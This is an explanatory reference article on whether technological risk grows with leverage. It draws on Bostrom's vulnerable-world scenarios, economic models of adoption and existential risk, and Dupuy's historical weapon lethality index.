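# Whether the risks of a general-purpose technology grow with its leverage, and how to measure that leverage

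## What does it mean for a technology to have leverage?

The leverage of a technology is the effect that a person or group can produce with it for a given input of people, money, material and time. A farmer with a tractor can plough in a morning a field that would take weeks to dig with a spade. Technology can also increase the harm that people can do with a given input. One soldier with a machine gun can kill more people in a minute than one with a musket, and a single aircrew with an atomic bomb can destroy a city. Whether a technology becomes more dangerous as it lets its users do more depends on several quantities that people often group together as "risk", and on who holds the technology as well as on what it can do.

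"Leverage" has no standard definition in the study of technological risk. In mechanics a lever multiplies a force, in finance leverage means borrowing to enlarge a bet, and writers on technology use the word loosely or describe the same thing without it. Nick Bostrom comes close to the sense used here in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he weighs how easy it is to cause an incident against how destructive the incident is. In one of his thought experiments, five semi-skilled people work for a year and build one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if this were possible. In another, five semi-skilled people work for a year and produce a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, and he expects civilisation to fall within a few years. The input is the same in both cases, so the difference in leverage comes entirely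 from the effect.

Bostrom's best-known case, "easy nukes", changes the input side of the ratio. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Leverage would then be much higher even if the explosion were no bigger than a real bomb's, because the input would be so much smaller.

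### General-purpose technologies

Leverage, as a ratio of effect to input, only makes sense for a stated task. A nuclear weapon has enormous leverage for destroying a city and almost none for anything else. A general-purpose technology, by contrast, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions. These three criteria come from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992). The category is broad, and the US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering alongside steam engines and semiconductors.

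Electricity is the usual example, and Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, trace its adoption in the United States. In 1894 it supplied about one per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Adoption was fastest between 1899 and 1919, levelled off around 1929, and spread strikingly evenly across industries. Early uses were unimaginative. Textile mills, for example, replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts. Productivity picked up only after 1915, as central power grids and machines with their own motors spread.

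Jovanovic and Rousseau also warn that general-purpose technologies are not clearly distinct from others, since most technologies have each of the defining traits to some degree. Electricity spread more widely than computers, but computers improved faster and led to more inventions.

Generality matters for risk because an improvement that engineers make for one task tends to carry over to others, some of them harmful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes better code and might therefore also write code to replicate itself. Harm is the purpose of a bomb, but a general-purpose technology acquires harmful uses along with its other uses. Estimating the extent of those harmful uses is separate from measuring how useful the technology is.

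### Four quantities behind one word

Technical writers do not agree on what "risk" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical senses. One is the probability of an unwanted event. Another is the event's expectation value, which is its probability times its severity. This sense entered risk analysis with the influential Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975. It is now standard in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other.

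Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the full set of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. They found it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. In their definition, each scenario $s_i$ has a probability $p_i$ and a damage $x_i$. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst, gives a curve that shows, for any level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

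Three useful quantities can be read off this curve. At the far right it runs out at what Kaplan and Garrick label the "maximum possible damage". The corresponding term here is the damage ceiling, the largest harm that a single event involving the technology could plausibly cause. ("Plausibly" is a weaker demand than "possibly", and people will argue about it.) At the left the curve shows the probability that any damaging event happens at all. Its mean is the expected harm, the sum over possible events of each event's probability times its harm:

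$$H = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

The fourth quantity is the speed of harm, or how fast damage accumulates once an event has begun. The curve doesn't show speed. An analyst could include it in each scenario's description, but two technologies with identical curves may still differ in whether anyone has time to intervene.

Two technologies can have the same expected harm but very different damage ceilings. Suppose one causes a million accidents a year, each killing one person, while the other has a one per cent chance each year of an event that kills 100 million. Expected harm is a million deaths a year in both cases, but the damage ceilings differ by a factor of 100 million. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a teaching text, also points out that the single figure does not show whether many small scenarios or a few very large ones account for most of the total. Expected harm is still useful because it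 puts very different technologies on one scale, but it should be reported with the damage ceiling.

### Cars and nuclear weapons

Real technologies come close to this made-up pair. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, or about 130 an hour, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). "Cars" here stands for all road vehicles, since motorcyclists make up nearly a third of the dead and more than half of all victims were not in a car. The typical fatal crash kills one person or a few. Even the worst, such as those involving a full coach or a burning fuel tanker, kill dozens and very occasionally hundreds. The damage ceiling for a single crash is therefore low, but a fatal crash somewhere today is almost certain, and the expected harm from all crashes is enormous.

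Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since August 1945, although Bostrom recalls that fallout from Castle Bravo, an American test in 1954, poisoned people on downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. They could do far more damage than that record suggests. *Plan A*, a simulation by the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security of an escalating war between the United States and Russia, puts the dead and injured at more than 90 million within the first few hours. The Washington Examiner's *Doomsday scenario* gives the split as 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured. Those numbers count only the immediate effects of the explosions, not fallout. They also depend on the particular war simulated, and Alexander Glaser, who helped build the simulation, told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that he and his colleagues did not mean it as a forecast.

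On these figures, a few hours of nuclear war would kill as many people as 29 years of road traffic at the 2025 rate. It is much less clear which technology has the higher expected harm. Expected deaths from nuclear war would equal road deaths if a war of this size had about a 3.4 per cent chance of happening each year. At one per cent, expected deaths would be about 340,000 a year, less than a third of the road toll. Nobody knows the true probability, and the absence of such a war since 1945 does not settle it, because if the chance had been a constant one per cent a year, there would still have been about a 45 per cent chance of eighty years without one. Counting deaths from fallout would lower the 3.4 per cent threshold, perhaps by a lot.

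The two cases differ more clearly in speed. Road deaths happen steadily in many small events, so governments can learn from them. A war that does most of its killing in an afternoon leaves no time to correct the safety rules. WHO reports that the global road death rate fell by 21 per cent between 2011 and 2025, although the world added more than a billion motor vehicles, and that ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021. Governments had years to pass laws, rebuild junctions and see what worked.

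### Risk elasticity

Does expected harm rise with leverage, and if so, how steeply? Economists have a convenient tool for questions of this shape. Risk elasticity is the percentage by which expected harm changes when leverage rises by one per cent. For a larger jump, from leverage $L_1$ to $L_2$, the average elasticity is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(H_2/H_1)}{\ln(L_2/L_1)}$$

If ten times the leverage brings ten times the expected harm, the elasticity of harm with respect to leverage is 1. If it brings a hundred times the harm, the elasticity is 2, and if it brings only twice the harm, the elasticity is about 0.3. An elasticity of zero means that expected harm does not change with leverage, and a negative elasticity means that expected harm falls as leverage rises.

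For a single type of event, expected harm is probability times damage, so its elasticity with respect to leverage is the sum of the elasticities of probability and damage. Suppose that a tenfold rise in leverage makes each accident ten times as large, but frightened users take precautions that make accidents a fifth as frequent. The damage elasticity is 1, the probability elasticity is about −0.7, and expected harm only doubles. Showing that expected harm grows with leverage therefore requires evidence about how often accidents happen as well as how large they are.

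Much of the writing on this subject either doesn't address how fast risk grows with leverage or assumes an answer. Grey and Segerie state that more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks, but they don't specify how fast the risks grow. They illustrate the claim with a rising curve, which they note in the caption represents no specific forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, do specify a rate. In their economic model, the damage a disaster does in each sector is proportional to the quality of the new technology, and the timing of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted it. If quality stands in for leverage and adoption stays fixed, the elasticity of damage with respect to leverage is exactly 1. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, and they defend it by arguing that misuse draws on the same capabilities as use.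 Adoption does not stay fixed in the model either, since a sensible planner who faces a faster-growing technology will eventually choose to roll it out more slowly.

Leverage is also hard to measure in practice, because it depends on the task and on which inputs one counts, and it has no agreed unit. For now, the elasticity is mostly useful for stating claims about leverage exactly.

### Concentrated effect and concentrated possession

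People often call dangerous technologies "concentrated", which can mean two different things. A technology has a concentrated effect if one act, or a few acts, can cause close to the worst harm the technology is capable of. It has concentrated possession if only a few actors have the means to cause that harm. The first definition needs a minimum level of harm, because otherwise cars would qualify, since one bad driver can cause the worst possible crash. A reasonable minimum is the destruction of a town.

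Each property can be present without the other, which gives four combinations. The sorting is this reference's own, as are the examples in it.

| | Few actors hold the means | Many actors hold the means |
|---|---|---|
| **One act can do vast harm** | Nuclear weapons | Matches, in dry and windy country |
| **Each act does limited harm** | Crewed spacecraft | Cars |

Matches are in the same row as nuclear weapons. One match can burn down a town in a dry week of summer, and practically everyone can get one. A nuclear war could still do thousands of times more damage, so two technologies in the same row need not be equally dangerous. By contrast, only a handful of states and companies can launch crewed spacecraft, and an accident typically kills only the few people on board.

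Three of Bostrom's scenarios also fit the table. "Easy nukes" belongs with the matches. "Safe first strike", in which a few nuclear powers gain a strong incentive to attack first, belongs with today's nuclear weapons. "Worse global warming" belongs with cars because no single driver or logger makes much difference, though in his scenario their combined effect devastates civilisation. A technology with a dispersed effect can do as much total harm as any other, but only if a great many people take part.

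The number of people who hold a destructive technology affects which kind of user is the main worry. Bostrom argues that if only one holder in a million would ever launch a nuclear first strike, a handful of holders is not so alarming. With so few, the risk depends on whether they face incentives that would tempt a normal government. Once millions of people hold the means, they almost certainly include the rare individual who wants to destroy a city for his own reasons.

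To classify AI, we have to judge separately whether one act with an AI system could do vast harm and whether only a few actors could perform that act. Five measures provide the evidence: the damage per act, the smallest group that could carry it out, the cost and scarce inputs required, the number of actors who have the technology, and how quickly the damage occurs compared with how quickly others can respond. A technology's classification can also change over time. One state had the atomic bomb in 1945, a second tested its own four years later, and Bostrom counted nine nuclear states in 2019.

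## Why would a more powerful technology carry more risk?

The simplest answer is that anything that can change the world a great deal can also make it much worse. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run consequences of AI, calls this the argument from large impacts. It has published two versions, which reach different conclusions.

The older version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. It starts from the claim that advanced AI will probably have a large impact compared with other developments of its time, and so is more likely than they are to alter humanity's long-term course. Other things being equal, people have more reason to influence developments with larger effects. AI also seems possible to influence, so it is especially worth trying to influence.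 This argument doesn't imply that AI is dangerous, because it would also apply to a technology that was certain to do good, if a little steering could make it do more good.

In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) reduce the argument for danger to two steps: AI development will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and "large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks". The link from impact to risk depends entirely on the second step, which they state without evidence.

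Both versions face the objection that nobody has said what counts as one development. AI Impacts asks why we should treat advanced AI as a single development, when we could as easily pick "modern science" or one small change to an algorithm. Any category will have a large impact if we define it broadly enough. Grace and Young give the example of electricity. The world would change enormously if power stations stopped running, yet nobody regards electricity producers as a threat to human survival.

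The objection holds for total impact, but not for every measure of power. If we put a thousand unrelated technologies into one category, the category's impact is the sum of their impacts and its expected harm is the sum of their expected harms. Both totals rise as we add technologies to the category, though the grouping puts nobody in more danger. The damage ceiling doesn't add up this way. Unless the technologies interact, the worst single event in the category is the worst event its most dangerous member could cause, however many harmless members we add. Grouping doesn't change leverage either, because leverage is defined for a stated task and input. Whether five people with a certain tool can destroy a city in a year doesn't depend on whether we classify the tool as "software" or "industry". An argument from power to risk should therefore start from leverage rather than impact.

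AI Impacts lists several smaller objections. An impact is large only relative to a baseline, and it is unclear whether that baseline is a world without AI or a world that stays as it is today. The link between size and importance is also only a rule of thumb. It can help us avoid spending half an hour choosing a flavour of jam, but it is much less useful for choosing between work on AI and work on better institutions, where both causes are vaguely big and one person's contribution to either is tiny. Grace and Young add the butterfly effect: if minor acts often have huge consequences, the argument seems to imply that we should never leave the house. A natural reply is that staying at home also has unforeseeable consequences, which we have no reason to expect to be better.

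We can infer large risks from large impacts, but only if we also assume that harms grow as fast as benefits. Suppose nobody knows whether a technology's net effect will be good or bad, and the possible effects follow a bell curve with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a net loss is about 16 per cent, and a loss of more than 10 is practically impossible. If the technology becomes ten times as powerful, and every possible effect becomes ten times as large, the chance of a net loss is still about 16 per cent, but the chance of a loss of more than 10 rises to 2.3 per cent. If society cannot survive a loss of that size, the technology has become a threat to society even though a net loss is no more likely than before.

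### When damage grows with quality

Acemoglu and Lensman build the same assumption into an economic model and work out how quickly a sensible society would adopt the technology. Each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology of quality $Q_O$ or switch to a new one of quality $Q_N$, which produces output of $\alpha Q_N$, where $\alpha$ measures how well the new technology suits the sector. The old technology improves at rate $g_O$ and the new one at a faster rate, $g_N$. A planner maximizes output net of damage and discounts the future at a rate $\rho$, which is higher than both growth rates.

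The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. The planner starts with a belief $\mu$ that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per year. The planner's belief falls the longer society goes without one. If the belief starts at 20 per cent and a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, the belief drops to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40.

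When a disaster strikes, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage of $\delta Q_N$ a year, where $\delta$ varies by sector. Most sectors would then want to go back to the old technology, but each has a probability $\eta$ of being unable to. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is a school system that cannot give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

Before any disaster, the planner switches a sector over if this year's extra output outweighs the expected loss. The expected loss is $\mu\lambda\eta$, the yearly chance that a disaster comes and traps the sector, times everything the trapped sector would lose from then on. If $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are the same everywhere, the rule reduces to a threshold $L$. The planner adopts the new technology in sectors where $\delta$ is below $L$ and waits in the others:

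$$\frac{L-\alpha}{\rho-g_N}=\frac{\alpha-Q_O/Q_N}{\mu\lambda\eta}-\frac{Q_O/Q_N}{\rho-g_O}$$

This example uses $\alpha=1$, a discount rate of 0.05, growth of 0.01 for the old technology, and a new technology that is already 1.2 times as good. It sets $\mu\lambda\eta$ to 0.005, the starting value in Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example. The right-hand side is then 33.3 minus 20.8, or 12.5, so $L = 1 + 12.5\,(0.05-g_N)$. The threshold is 1.375 if the new technology improves at 2 per cent a year and 1.125 if it improves at 4 per cent. A sector with a $\delta$ of 1.25 should therefore switch at once in the slower case and hold back in the faster one, even though the new technology is equally good today in both.

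A more powerful technology carries more risk because damage that grows faster adds up to a larger total loss. If damage grows at 4 per cent a year and is discounted at 5 per cent, its present value shrinks by only about one per cent a year, so the total is 100 times the first year's damage. If it grows at 2 per cent, the total is only 33 times the first year's damage. Faster growth also means that a short delay loses a smaller share of the technology's value, because more of that value lies in the distant future.

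Faster growth also widens the gap between the new technology and the old, which favours adoption. The worked example leaves out this effect by fixing the quality ratio at 1.2. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, from some date onwards, the effect favouring caution outweighs this one. In their numerical example, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology improves at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years at 3.8 per cent.

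The result holds only if the damage is large. If $\delta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, a sector still produces more than it destroys after a disaster, and faster growth speeds up optimal adoption. The result also assumes that damage is proportional to $Q_N$. That is plausible for disinformation, which does more damage when an AI system writes better, but the relationship could easily be different elsewhere. If the damage were a fixed amount, output would outgrow it, and faster growth would be a reason to adopt sooner.

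Private firms adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose that $\delta$ is spread evenly between 1 and 5 and that a firm bears only the square root of its sector's damage multiple, as in one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations. With growth of 2 per cent in the worked example, the planner would use the new technology in 9 per cent of sectors, and firms would use it in 22 per cent. With growth of 4 per cent, the shares are 3 and 7 per cent. Faster growth makes firms more cautious, but at either rate they expose more than twice as many sectors as the planner would. A tax on use can correct this if it equals the expected damage that firms ignore. If the government cannot tailor taxes to each sector, it can still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the chance of a disaster is low enough.

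### Growth against extinction

Human extinction is permanent, unlike a loss of output in one sector. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simple model, society chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone.

How long society should keep using the AI depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He shows that society should keep using the AI until this ratio rises to the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the target is 10. The ratio rises as people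 get richer, because each additional purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into well-being.

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries about a one in three chance of extinction. Jones also considers a bounded utility function, under which well-being approaches a maximum as consumption grows. With a standard measure of risk aversion set at 2, the ratio reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. Society stops after 4.5 years, having run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

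If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the target falls to 5. The ratio is already 6, so society should not use the AI at all under either utility function. Jones describes his two risk values as "completely made up", and doubling the risk reduces the recommended period of use from forty years to zero.

In a second model, society faces the danger once, when it adopts the technology, and then enjoys the benefits permanently. Jones calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking for growth of 10 per cent a year and for a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite, each with and without medical advances that halve the death rate.

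| Utility function | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Bounded, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Bounded, risk aversion 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If utility is bounded, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, since people who are already comfortable have little well-being left to gain from more wealth. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they add years of life, which are also what extinction would take away.

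Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer the bounded case, which fits most estimates of how people treat risks to their own consumption. They also doubt that ordinary people's preferences will decide the matter, because a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the choice. They think these people's public record suggests an unusual tolerance for existential risk. If so, the logarithmic row may describe what happens better than the other two, even though fewer people would endorse it.

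Jones believes that the benefits and dangers of AI go together, and that AI is most likely to threaten survival in a world where it also greatly raises living standards. His models don't establish this, because the growth rate and the risk are independent parameters. The simple model does imply, however, that the accumulated danger rises with the logarithm of wealth, and therefore much more slowly than wealth itself. At 10 per cent annual growth and one per cent annual risk, each doubling of consumption takes about seven years and carries about a 6.7 per cent chance of extinction, whether consumption is rising from one to two times its starting level or from 16 to 32 times.

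### Danger that rises and then falls

In Jones's model, society can only continue or stop. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) models a society that can also spend some of its new wealth on safety. The yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption and falls with the "safety goods" that society produces. Under moderate assumptions, the risk follows an inverted U as the economy grows. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. The period near the top of the curve is a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to pay for much protection.

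The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the model's assumption that consumption drives risk. According to a forum post, *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thinks the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, and that without the link to consumption the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* with technology as the source of risk, and they believe the new version answers his objection.

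In the rebuilt model the level of technology, $A$, sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a fraction $x$ of this and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or by paying for systems that detect new pandemics. The hazard $h$, which is the yearly rate at which an existential catastrophe threatens, is

$$h = k\,A^{a}x^{b},\qquad b>a>0,\quad b>1$$

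where $k$ is a constant. (The paper itself writes δ, α and β for $h$, $a$ and $b$, which would clash with Acemoglu and Lensman's symbols.) The exponent $a$ is the elasticity of the hazard with respect to technology when society's choice of $x$ stays the same. If $a$ is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard.

The condition that $b$ exceeds $a$ matters because, with consumption $C$ equal to $Ax$, the formula can be rewritten as $h = kA^{a-b}C^{b}$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, a society that holds its consumption steady and puts all further progress into safety will see the hazard fall. If $b$ is no larger than $a$, such a society stays in danger forever unless it lets consumption shrink towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat as equivalent to the destruction of civilisation. They therefore assume that safety measures can eventually reduce the hazard faster than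 new technology raises it, if people are willing to spend enough on them.

Their planner at first gives up no consumption to reduce risk. While society is poor, extra consumption is worth more than a slightly lower risk, so $x$ stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later, as the future becomes more valuable and further consumption matters less, the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption. Whether this is enough depends, as in Jones's models, on whether utility is bounded. If risk aversion is above 1, utility is bounded and the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is 1 or below, catastrophe is eventually certain.

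Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate one such path, starting in 1949, with a hazard today of about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard peaks around 2049, and the probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. With their parameter values ($a=1$, $b=2$, risk aversion 1.5), a one per cent improvement in technology raises the hazard by one per cent before the planner starts to act. In the long run, once safety policy has matured, the same improvement is associated with a hazard about 0.2 per cent lower. The elasticity changes sign because people respond to the technology, which is itself as dangerous as ever.

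Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. The economist Matt Clancy reports in New Things Under the Sun, a newsletter about innovation research, that drugs and medical devices now account for more than 10 per cent of American patents, up from a long-run level of about 2 per cent. He also cites an estimate by Singla that the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules rose from almost nothing in 1970 to a trillion dollars in 2018. But most of these inventions and rules protect individuals from illness and accidents, so they are weak evidence of how much societies spend on guarding against catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think the true total is far higher when counted more broadly.

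Wealth may also fail to make people safer when rivals fear each other. A participant in a forum discussion of the early model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that governments can pursue dangerous weapons for fear of conquest, no matter how high consumption is. The model excludes this problem because it assumes a planner who acts for all of humanity and has no rivals.

### Whether speed adds to the danger

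If the hazard will fall once technology is advanced enough, a society that advances faster spends less time in danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, jumping ten years ahead today raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Halting is the worst choice, because a society that stops partway faces the same risk every year forever and eventually suffers a catastrophe. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

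This appears to contradict Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, but the two models deal with different choices. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can keep using a safe old technology and learn about the danger by waiting. Waiting is not safe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because the dangerous technology already exists. Which model fits depends on whether most of the risk comes from technologies people already have or ones they have yet to adopt.

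Trammell and Aschenbrenner also distinguish state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it. Their argument for speed works best for state risk. Transition risk is more like Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the number of pulls. To include transition risk, they let the hazard also depend on the pace of progress raised to a power $\zeta$, which nobody has measured. Leaving policy aside, faster progress lowers total risk if $\zeta$ is below 1, makes no difference if it is exactly 1 (the case Jones's models imply), and raises total risk if it is above 1. A power above 1 would mean, for instance, that developing two risky technologies at once is more dangerous than developing one after the other.

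The case for speed also depends on safety keeping pace. In one of their counterexamples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology. If technology advances slowly, total risk stays finite and humanity has some chance of survival, but faster progress on the same safety schedule makes catastrophe certain. They also accept that speeding up particular technologies can be much better than speeding up everything. Faster progress on vaccines and slower progress on engineering pathogens would probably reduce pandemic risk more than any general change of pace.

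A safer substitute can give people more energy with less risk. Clancy summarises a 2012 model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which fossil fuels start out ahead of renewable energy, so inventors work on fossil fuels and their lead grows. Without government intervention, the economy ends in climate catastrophe. A carbon tax and research subsidies can shift inventors to renewables until renewables become the better technology, after which the government may no longer need to intervene. If fossil fuels have no good substitute, however, growth in the model must slow permanently or even stop to avoid catastrophe.

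Any conclusion about speed depends on how steeply the hazard rises with output, and economists have so far chosen that curve by assumption. Growiec and Prettner examine a future in which AI runs the economy and nobody spends anything on safety. They discuss Aschenbrenner's original formula, in which a one per cent rise in consumption always raises the hazard by a fixed percentage, but use two milder curves in their calculations. In the first, the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption, so a one per cent rise in consumption raises it by about 0.43 per cent when consumption is ten times the subsistence level and by about 0.22 per cent at a hundred times. In the second, the hazard levels off below a fixed maximum, so a one per cent rise in consumption eventually adds almost nothing to it. They still conclude that large spending on AI safety is worthwhile because humanity stands to lose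 so much, but this doesn't show that any of the three curves is right.

### Why technology has mostly done good

None of these models explains why technology has, on the whole, benefited people even as it became far more powerful. Clancy offers three reasons, all of which concern inventors and the people who oversee them more than the technologies themselves. These reasons suggest when to expect technology to remain beneficial as it grows more powerful.

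Invention takes effort, and people seldom make the effort unless they expect to gain from it. They can gain by using the invention themselves or by trading it, and they can trade it only if others want it. Most inventors therefore aim to produce benefits.

The difficulty of research also protects society. Frontier research needs ever larger teams of specialists. Someone who wants to spread a disease has to recruit them in secret, without any of them refusing or reporting the plan, whereas someone who wants to cure one can recruit openly. This handicap grows as research gets harder.

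Clancy's remaining reason is that progress also equips the people who try to prevent harm. Wiretaps, satellites and sewage monitoring for new pathogens all came from the same general advance in technology. Because open work moves faster than secret work, the authorities tend to get better tools than the people they are watching, and in a democracy they broadly use those tools in the common interest.

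Clancy admits that these tendencies have often failed. Inventors did not foresee what burning fossil fuels would do to the climate. Armies have organised large teams to develop weapons in secret, and authoritarian governments have used technology to oppress people. The military case is the most awkward for his argument. The need for large teams keeps destructive inventions away from individuals and small groups, but it has never stopped governments, which can pay thousands of specialists, appeal to their patriotism and punish anyone who talks.

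He worries that AI could remove the need for a team. He imagines a clever, fairly wealthy and deeply disturbed person who develops biological weapons with the help of a language model trained on the whole scientific literature. The AI, which has no goals of its own in this story, supplies expertise that would otherwise have required many collaborators, any one of whom might have refused. A pathogen may be able to do no more damage than before, but making one takes much less input, and that alone raises the leverage. More people would also be able to make one.

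Grace and Young describe the same route to disaster in an argument they call "catastrophic tools". AI could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. This argument is more specific than the argument from large impacts, because it explains how AI would add to the danger. Grace and Young list two replies. People don't necessarily use a catastrophic technology they have developed, and technologies destructive enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

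AI's effect on Clancy's other two reasons is less clear. Most inventors would still want to sell something useful. The authorities could also use AI to spot a dangerous project or develop a vaccine sooner. But they would have to watch far more people, and a project run by one person with a computer would give them fewer purchases to trace and no colleagues to question.

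## Did harm grow with the power of earlier technologies?

Economists who model the dangers of technology have mostly had to assume how steeply danger rises with power. We can try to measure this relationship for weapons, because armies have counted their losses for centuries. Weapons are also where harm should be most likely to rise in step with leverage, since their designers want more leverage for a single task, killing people.

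### A score for every weapon

The military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to put every important weapon in history on a single scale. He did this for the US Army in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964). Each weapon receives a score, which analysts now call its Theoretical Lethality Index, from the product of six factors:

$$\text{TLI}=F\times T\times E\times R\times A\times D$$

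Here $F$ is the number of strikes the weapon can make in an hour under ideal conditions, $T$ is the number of people each strike can hit, and $E$ is the likelihood that a hit puts someone out of action. $A$ is accuracy and $D$ is reliability. The range factor $R$ is 1 plus the square root of the range in thousands of yards, so each extra yard adds less to $R$ than the one before.

A swordsman can strike 100 blows an hour, and Dupuy assumed that one in five would disable an opponent, which gives a score of 20. An archer with a longbow can also take 100 shots an hour, at a range of 250 yards. The longbow's score is 100 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 34. For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied the total by the square root of the machine's speed, and added an allowance for its ability to survive hits.

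| Weapon | Theoretical Lethality Index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus (an early firearm) | 10 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 154 |
| 18th-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| American 105 mm howitzer | 644,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |
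| 20-kiloton nuclear weapon | 48,550,000 |
| One-megaton nuclear weapon | 661,500,000 |

These are the values in the 1964 study. Dupuy went on revising his method, so lists in later books differ.

The index rose unevenly. The arquebus scores half as much as a sword because it was slow, inaccurate and prone to misfire. Most of the increase came after 1850, with rapid-fire weapons and high explosives.

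The very high scores also depend on Dupuy's unrealistic assumption that the targets are packed together, with four square feet for each man. A shell that bursts over 2,700 square feet therefore counts as hitting 675 people. For nuclear weapons, he used the area of blast damage and left out heat and radiation. The 20-kiloton bomb's score of nearly 49 million is the number of men who could stand in that area at the same density.

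As a measure of leverage, the index covers a weapon's effect but very little of the input. It scores one weapon over one hour and leaves out the factories, the supply lines and the cost. Chris Lawrence, president of the Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's research, wrote in 2001 that he had never seen an analysis comparing lethality with cost. The scoring is also partly guesswork. According to Taylor's *Consistent Scoring of Weapons and Aggregation of Forces* (1997), Dupuy knew that his method was arbitrary but thought this mattered less if he applied it consistently. The scores are good enough to show that a howitzer is thousands of times as lethal as a musket, but not whether it is 10,000 or 20,000 times as lethal.

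### How armies responded

Soldiers adapt as weapons improve. Dupuy took typical forces of 100,000 men from four wars, added up the scores of each force's weapons, and compared the total with the area the force occupied.

| | Napoleonic Wars | American Civil War | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total index (millions) | 5.5 | 14.3 | 232.8 | 1,280.5 |
| Area occupied (square miles) | 8.05 | 10.3 | 140 | 1,727 |
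| Square miles per million points | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Hours for reserves to cross the area | 3.0 | 3.3 | 8.5 | 3.9 |

Between Napoleon's time and the Second World War, the lethality of an army of 100,000 men rose 233-fold, and the area it occupied rose 215-fold. Its density fell from about 12,400 men per square mile to fewer than 60, so a shell that would have hit many men in a Napoleonic column now mostly hit empty ground.

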